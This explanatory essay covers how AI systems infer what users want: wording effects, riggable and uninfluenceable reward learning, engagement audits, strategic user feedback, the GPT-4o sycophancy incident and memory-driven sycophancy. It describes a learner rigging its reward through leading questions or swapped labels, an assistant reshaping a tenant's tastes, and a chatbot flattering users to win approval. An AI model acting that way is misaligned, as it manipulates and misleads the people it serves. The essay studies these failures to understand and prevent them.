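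A learner should act differently depending on who is right. If the tenant is discovering a preference, the assistant should offer practice, such as a few trial commutes, and give less weight to early answers. If the tenant is constructing a preference, practice may only make the effect of the first wording last. The assistant would then have to choose a wording with no basis for calling it more accurate than another.

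### A learner that can move its target

When wording affects answers, a learner can score better by choosing the wording that produces the answer that is easiest to satisfy. This can happen without anyone programming it to manipulate, as long as the learner chooses its own questions and its success is measured against the preferences it ends up inferring. Boerstler and colleagues cite work by Chan and others in which the nature and source of feedback affected people's kidney-allocation judgements, so there is some evidence that such influence occurs.

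Suppose half of all tenants want a flat near work and half want a quiet one. The right flat is worth 10 points to a tenant who wants to be near work and 6 to one who wants quiet, and the wrong flat is worth nothing. The assistant asks one question and takes the answer at face value. If the wording is neutral, tenants always answer truthfully. If it stresses the commute, 80 per cent of the tenants who want quiet also say "near". If it stresses noise, 60 per cent of the tenants who want to be near work say "quiet".

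| Wording | Tenants who say "near" | Average score by the assistant's own count | Average value to the tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50% | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Stresses the commute | 90% | 9.6 | 5.6 |
| Stresses noise | 20% | 6.8 | 5.0 |

The assistant stresses the commute because it gets more points when people say "near". It would even accept one point less from every outcome to use this wording, since 8.6 is still more than 8. That would hurt tenants of both types.

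*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) defines two properties that guard against this. A learning process is *unriggable* if the learner's actions can't change the average final probability it assigns to each reward function. The assistant's process fails this condition because its average final probability for "near" is 90 per cent under one wording and 20 per cent under another.

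The stronger property is *uninfluenceable* learning, in which the learner only ever discovers facts about its environment. If h is everything the learner has observed and μ is a possible environment, its belief in a reward function R must be

P(R | h) = sum over μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

The learner's actions affect what it finds out about μ, but the link from μ to R is fixed in advance. An assistant that learns this way treats the answer "near" as evidence of what the tenant prefers. With the commute wording, 90 of every 100 tenants say "near" and only 50 of them mean it. The assistant's probability that a tenant prefers "near" therefore rises only to 56 per cent if the tenant says "near", and falls to zero if the tenant says "quiet". The average is 0.9 × 56 per cent, which equals the original 50 per cent. Leading questions no longer raise the assistant's score, and it scores highest with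 the neutral wording because it learns most from the answers.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because a correct update can't be expected to move a belief in a known direction. The converse holds only if the set of possible environments is rich enough. Suppose the assistant could secretly swap the labels on the "near" and "quiet" buttons. The average probability would stay at 50 per cent, so the process would be unriggable, but the assistant would learn the opposite of what each tenant wanted. It might swap the labels if it knew that the only available flats were of the kind the tenant didn't want.

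Uninfluenceable learning requires someone to specify beforehand which facts determine the reward. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* gives the example of a machine that learns its goal by asking a parent, where both "asking" and "parent" would need definitions. "What the tenant really prefers" also needs a definition. It is a fact to learn if the tenant discovers preferences, but if the tenant constructs them, the designer has to name a substitute, such as the answer the tenant would have given to a particular wording on a particular day. The paper leaves open whether some processes could be almost unriggable and easier to specify.

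*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines the case in which a person's preferences change, partly because of the learner's actions. Suppose a tenant who loves quiet would get 6 points a year from a suburban flat and 2 from one in the city centre. After a year in the centre, the tenant would come to love the bustle and value the centre at 12 points a year and the suburb at 3. The assistant must choose a flat for two years.

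| Whose taste counts | Suburb | City centre |
|---|---|---|
| The taste the tenant has in each year | 12 | 14 |
| The taste the tenant has now | 12 | 4 |
| The taste the tenant has at the end | 12 | 24 |

These numbers don't settle what the assistant should do. If it measures satisfaction by the taste the tenant has at the time, it moves the tenant to the centre against their present wishes, because the move makes them easier to please. If it uses only the present taste, it prevents this, but it would also oppose changes that people welcome, such as coming to enjoy a new kind of music. If it requires the centre to score higher on both tastes, the tenant stays in the suburb, because the centre scores lower on the present one.

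An assistant that looks only one year ahead also chooses the suburb, by 6 points to 2. It has no incentive to change the tenant's taste for the sake of later rewards, but it can still do so. If the first year in the centre were worth 7 points, it would choose the centre and change the tenant's taste as a side effect. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight criteria for acting on behalf of someone whose preferences change, and finds that each either permits influence the person may not want or is too cautious to be much help.

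## Evidence from deployed systems and their users

Most deployed systems ask their users few questions and infer what people want from clicks, viewing time and ratings. In April 2023, for example, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a post or spend at least two minutes on it. Nobody can check such inferences against a record of users' true preferences, but researchers can compare one imperfect sign of preference with another, or change what users believe about the system and see whether they behave differently.

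### What engagement selects and what people say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the tweets Twitter's algorithm selected with the tweets users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

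The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the most recent tweets, in standard deviations.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Wish to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |

Overall, people liked the algorithm's selection very slightly better. If ratings followed a bell curve, a person would prefer a random tweet from the algorithm to a random recent one about 52 per cent of the time, or about 45 per cent of the time for political tweets. The algorithm also picked more partisan tweets, and reading its selection made people feel worse about their political opponents.

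Twitter's experiments found that the ranking algorithm made people spend more time on the site. If a person's choices define their preferences, as Samuelson proposed, this counts as success. But users reported that the algorithm did worse than chronological order for political tweets.

The audit shows this gap but not which side is closer to people's true preferences. Someone who says no to angry political tweets may be reporting a considered wish or giving the answer that sounds better in a survey. Rating about twenty tweets one at a time is also different from scrolling past them. Date order isn't a neutral baseline either, because the algorithm's past recommendations influence whom people follow.

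Milli and colleagues also simulated a timeline of the ten tweets each person said they most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's selection, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Asking people what they want may therefore reduce impulsive choices without removing partisan ones, which some people apparently endorse on reflection. However, the simulation could only choose from about twenty tweets, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm. People might have welcomed civil tweets from their opponents if there had been more of them.

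### When longer sessions are worth less

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that such gaps can arise even on a platform run only for its users' welfare, so companies putting profit before their users is not the only possible explanation. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest would rather the host took it away.

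In their model, each user has an impulsive side, "system 1", and a reflective side, "system 2", whose preferences count as the true ones. System 2 gets an average value of v from each item until it has had enough. After each item, it remains interested with probability q. Once it has lost interest, system 1 may keep the user watching anyway, with probability p after each item. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the *moreishness* of the content. Each item also takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. If the user visits at all, then on average

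items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each formula covers the time when system 2 is interested, and the second covers the time when only system 1 keeps the user there. System 2 decides whether to visit and stays away if the net value would be negative. Suppose v is 1.4 and W is 1.

| Content | q | p | Average items watched | Net value to the user |
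|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 2.4 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.0 |
| Even more moreish | 0.80 | 0.67 | 7 | 0 |
| Too moreish | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

Two of these changes lengthen the average session from five items to six, but one increases the user's benefit and the other halves it. A platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart, so session length fails Skalse and colleagues' test of identifiability.

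Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only the moreishness of content varies, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with no net value. More moreish content lengthens sessions as long as the user keeps visiting, so engagement rises until the user is indifferent between visiting and staying away. Any further increase in moreishness makes the user quit abruptly, just after engagement has peaked.

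Moreish content may also be more valuable, so it isn't always bad. Suppose v starts at 1.4 and rises by 0.8 times p. As p goes from 0 to 0.5, net value rises from 2 to 3 and sessions get longer. Beyond that point, sessions keep getting longer but net value falls. When p is 0.84, sessions last about ten items and net value is zero.

The model explains how a platform can mistake a bias for a preference, but it doesn't prove that this happened on Twitter. It also assumes that the reflective side's preferences are the true ones, which the audit couldn't establish. A platform that accepts this assumption still needs information other than session length, such as whether people say they were glad they watched.

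### The music-player experiment

In Kleinberg's model, users stay too long because their impulsive side doesn't think ahead. Users who plan ahead can also behave misleadingly to steer an algorithm, and Shirali's theory describes when they benefit from doing so. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people adapt their behavior to what they believe about an algorithm.

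Cen and colleagues built a music player resembling Spotify and recruited 750 people to use it for two five-minute sessions. Participants could like, dislike, skip or restart each song and jump to any point in it. The researchers analysed data from 657 people, after excluding 28 who had technical problems, 50 who failed attention checks and 15 whose behaviour was extremely unusual.

All participants were told to use the player in the first session as they would a service like Spotify. The researchers varied two things at random, which gave six groups.

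| Condition | What participants read |
|---|---|
| Incentive, before both sessions | Either that an algorithm would learn their taste and recommend songs to them at the end, or that the study would learn what the general population likes |
| Information, before the second session | Either that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, or that it would pay more attention to listening time, or nothing new |

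The player actually chose songs at random, regardless of what people did. This was essential because people who behave differently on a real service also get different songs, so an observer can't tell whether the songs or the users' beliefs about the algorithm caused a later change in behaviour.

People who read that likes and dislikes mattered most rated 11.7 songs on average in the second session, while those who read that listening time mattered most rated 6.4. The ratio is about 1.8, although the paper's abstract gives it as 1.9. After adjusting for behaviour in the first session, the first group rated 2.9 more songs than people who read nothing new, and the second group rated 3.0 fewer.

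Expecting personal recommendations also changed how people behaved. Those who expected them rated 3.6 more songs, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, clicked other controls 6.9 more times and spent roughly a fifth less time on each song. Cen and colleagues interpret this as an effort to train the algorithm quickly instead of enjoying the music. People who skip more also hear more songs and so have more to rate, but the researchers report that their conclusions hold when they analyse the proportion of songs rated.

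### Strategy or compliance?

Participants might have done what they thought the researchers wanted, which psychologists call *experimenter demand*. For example, someone who reads that likes matter may press the like button more often to be helpful. Cen and colleagues give three reasons why this can't be the main explanation.

The paper's best argument concerns the incentive condition. Participants who were promised recommendations behaved differently on every measure, though they had little basis for guessing what the researchers expected, since each participant read only one version and it didn't say which behaviour the algorithm would track.

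They also point out that people changed behaviour that their instructions hadn't mentioned. Those who read about listening time gave fewer likes and dislikes, which is hard to explain as obedience. Their other example is that people who read about likes varied their listening time less from song to song, but this difference wasn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

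The third argument is that age groups responded differently to the promise of recommendations, which added 5.6 quick skips for people under 35 and only 1.3 for older people. Cen and colleagues argue that experimenter demand effects shouldn't depend on age, though younger and older people could differ in how they try to please a researcher.

One result fits the strategic explanation less well. If people rate songs to get better recommendations, learning which behaviour counts should affect those who expect recommendations more than those who don't. Cen and colleagues found no significant evidence of this, which they call surprising. They suggest that people assume from experience that likes matter most, regardless of what they read. Alternatively, some participants may have followed the instructions about likes without thinking about a reward.

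The experiment shows that the amount of feedback people give depends on what they believe about the algorithm as well as on the songs. A service that saw ratings rise from 6.4 to 11.7 songs per session after an update might conclude that its recommendations had improved, even if only the description of the algorithm had changed. The experiment doesn't show that people lied. Someone who rates twice as many songs may be reporting their taste accurately each time, which would give the learner more information. The main measure adds likes and dislikes together, so it can't be used to tell how many ratings were false.

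Because this was a randomised experiment outside a deployed system, it gives good evidence of causation but weaker evidence of how common the behaviour is. Real services seldom tell users exactly what they track, and users form their beliefs over months. Choosing music is also low-stakes, and people may behave differently when an algorithm selects their news or offers them work.

### What users say about steering algorithms

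After the experiment, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their own algorithms or "hide" things from them. About 47 per cent described doing so, 28 per cent did not, and the rest gave unclear answers.

The 47 per cent figure is rough. ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions, and the share it counted as strategic had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples of strategic behaviour and came straight after an experiment on the subject, which may have encouraged people to recall or exaggerate such behaviour.

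The individual answers are more informative because they describe ratings that were misleading. Two participants said they had given a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they disliked because they wanted more rock or punk. Another sometimes withholds a thumbs-up from a song they like so that similar artists don't fill their recommendations. A learner that takes these ratings at face value will overestimate how much the first two participants like the song and underestimate how much the third likes theirs, although it may still learn something useful about the genres.

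*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) reports similar behaviour in a survey of 100 US TikTok users. Nearly 60 per cent said they act to influence their future feed. When asked about an incognito mode that wouldn't affect recommendations, 28 said they would use TikTok differently. Ten would watch things they now avoid because they don't want to be associated with them, nine would watch things they don't want to clog their feed, and nine would explore more. The first reason concerns privacy or embarrassment at least as much as steering, so the answers don't all describe the same threat to preference elicitation.

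People steer recommendations according to their own theory of how the algorithm works, which may be wrong. Haupt and colleagues asked respondents what they would watch to get more sports videos if none were on offer. Most chose videos about beard-cutting and weight loss over alternatives such as dog training. More than half explained their choices in terms of which topics are traditionally for men or for women. An algorithm that isn't designed to account for this reasoning might infer that they are interested in beard-cutting.

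Haupt and colleagues suggest that services could rely instead on explicit feedback, such as likes and follows, but users can easily give dishonest likes. One of their respondents reports liking videos they don't actually like, to see more of that type. The Blink-182 ratings were also explicit feedback.

The respondents in both surveys were online workers who volunteered, and Haupt's were older than typical TikTok users. The surveys support the claim that strategic feedback is common enough to matter, but they don't measure what share of a service's data it affects. Someone who reports steering every week may do so in one click out of a thousand. The service can't identify those clicks, because a strategic like looks identical to a sincere one.

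### Thumbs-up and the flattering chatbot

Sincere approval can also mislead a learner. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

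OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated replies more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, including whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

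A useful signal can have this effect. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 on the primary signal and 0.9 on user approval.

| Weight on the primary signal | Weight on approval | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

With the second set of weights, training favours flattery, even though neither the replies nor anyone's opinion of them has changed.

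OpenAI's tests mostly failed to catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. It also ran an *A/B test*, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares the results, and these users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

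The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use. If approval overstates the value of flattery during training, it will do so again in the test, and held-out prediction has the same weakness.

A thumbs-up shows that someone approved of a reply when they read it, but not why. Suppose ChatGPT tells someone that their weak business plan is brilliant, and they press thumbs-up. They may want encouragement and know that the praise is exaggerated. They may enjoy the praise but, on reflection, wish for honest criticism. Or they may believe the plan is brilliant, like Ron, who asks for the wrong medicine because he is misinformed. All three people would give the same rating, but only the first got what they wanted under every interpretation of "true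 preference".

The case shows that approval helps find faults but is risky to maximise. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But training on approval reinforces whatever raises it, and flattery can raise it without making the reply more useful.

How much the ratings contributed is less certain. The update also changed how the model handled memory and recent data, among other things, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI didn't publish a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the ratings. The ratings came from many users, so the case doesn't show how well a system would learn about one person from that person's approval.

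OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help people who enjoy flattery and regret it later. It would help less for people who never discover that the praise was false, or whose tastes change as they get used to it. OpenAI also promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good.

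### Assistants that remember

Many assistants now keep a memory of past conversations, which gives them more evidence about each user. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence that it did so generally. Tests in 2026 examined the link between memory and sycophancy more closely.

*OP-Bench* (2026) tests assistants for *over-personalisation*, the excessive use of what they remember about someone. Assistants with memory generally over-personalised severely, and those with more sophisticated memory systems tended to do so more. With memory on, replies also contained more deferential and agreeable language, whatever the user's background and interests. This suggests that the assistants weren't responding to evidence that particular users like agreement. The prompt used with memory may be partly responsible, since it asked the model to act as the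 user's friend and make its replies engaging.

*Recalling Too Well* (2026) examines what a memory system retains from a conversation in which the user is wrong. The assistant supported the user's mistake in some simulated conversations and pushed back in others, and the researchers then measured how often it was sycophantic later. With a memory system called Zep, pushing back reduced the rate of sycophancy from 24.8 to 15.7 per cent on moral questions and from 8.5 to 3.6 per cent on scientific ones. When the user admitted the mistake, the rate dropped sharply with every memory system tested.

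An assistant's memory therefore reflects its own earlier behaviour as well as the user's views. If it agreed with the user last month, it is more likely to agree today, and it could easily mistake the result for a stable preference. The effect of admitted mistakes is more encouraging because it suggests that users can correct the record. But these users were simulated and stated their corrections clearly, while real people often change their minds without saying so.

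Neither result shows whether an assistant becomes agreeable because of what it knows about a particular user or because it has any profile at all. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) can separate these explanations because it puts the same question to a model with no profile, with the user's own profile, and with the profile of someone as different from the user as possible. If the wrong profile increases sycophancy as much as the right one, the extra agreement isn't personalisation in any useful sense. If only the right profile does so, the model is using information about the user, but may still be wrong to infer that the user wants agreement.

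### Telling models to infer what users want

Developers increasingly ask their models to make such inferences. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) says that interpreting specific instructions is no longer enough, and that models also need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where instructions give no guidance. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection, "consider context carefully", explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's view of what people want.

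This kind of evidence is harder to interpret than answers to designed queries. Suppose the tenant once asked the assistant to find ground-floor flats for a grandmother. If the assistant's memory records only "looks for ground-floor flats", it omits the reason for the request, and the assistant may leave out the best upstairs flats. The tenant never sees those flats, so has no reason to complain. One query asking whether the tenant minds stairs would settle the matter.

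OpenAI reports overall compliance with the Spec of 72 per cent for GPT-4o, 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 per cent for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures predate the October update and cover every aspect of behaviour, including personality and tone. The two newer models behave as OpenAI intends more often than GPT-4o does, but an overall rate doesn't measure how often a model correctly infers what a particular person wants.

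Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Inferring preferences produces many difficult cases. Suppose someone asks an assistant in March to talk them out of buying clothes late at night, then asks it at midnight in June to order a jacket. They may be acting on the impulse they wanted help resisting, or they may have changed their mind. The assistant can't tell which from its records, so it would have to ask, and an answer given at midnight might also come from the impulse.
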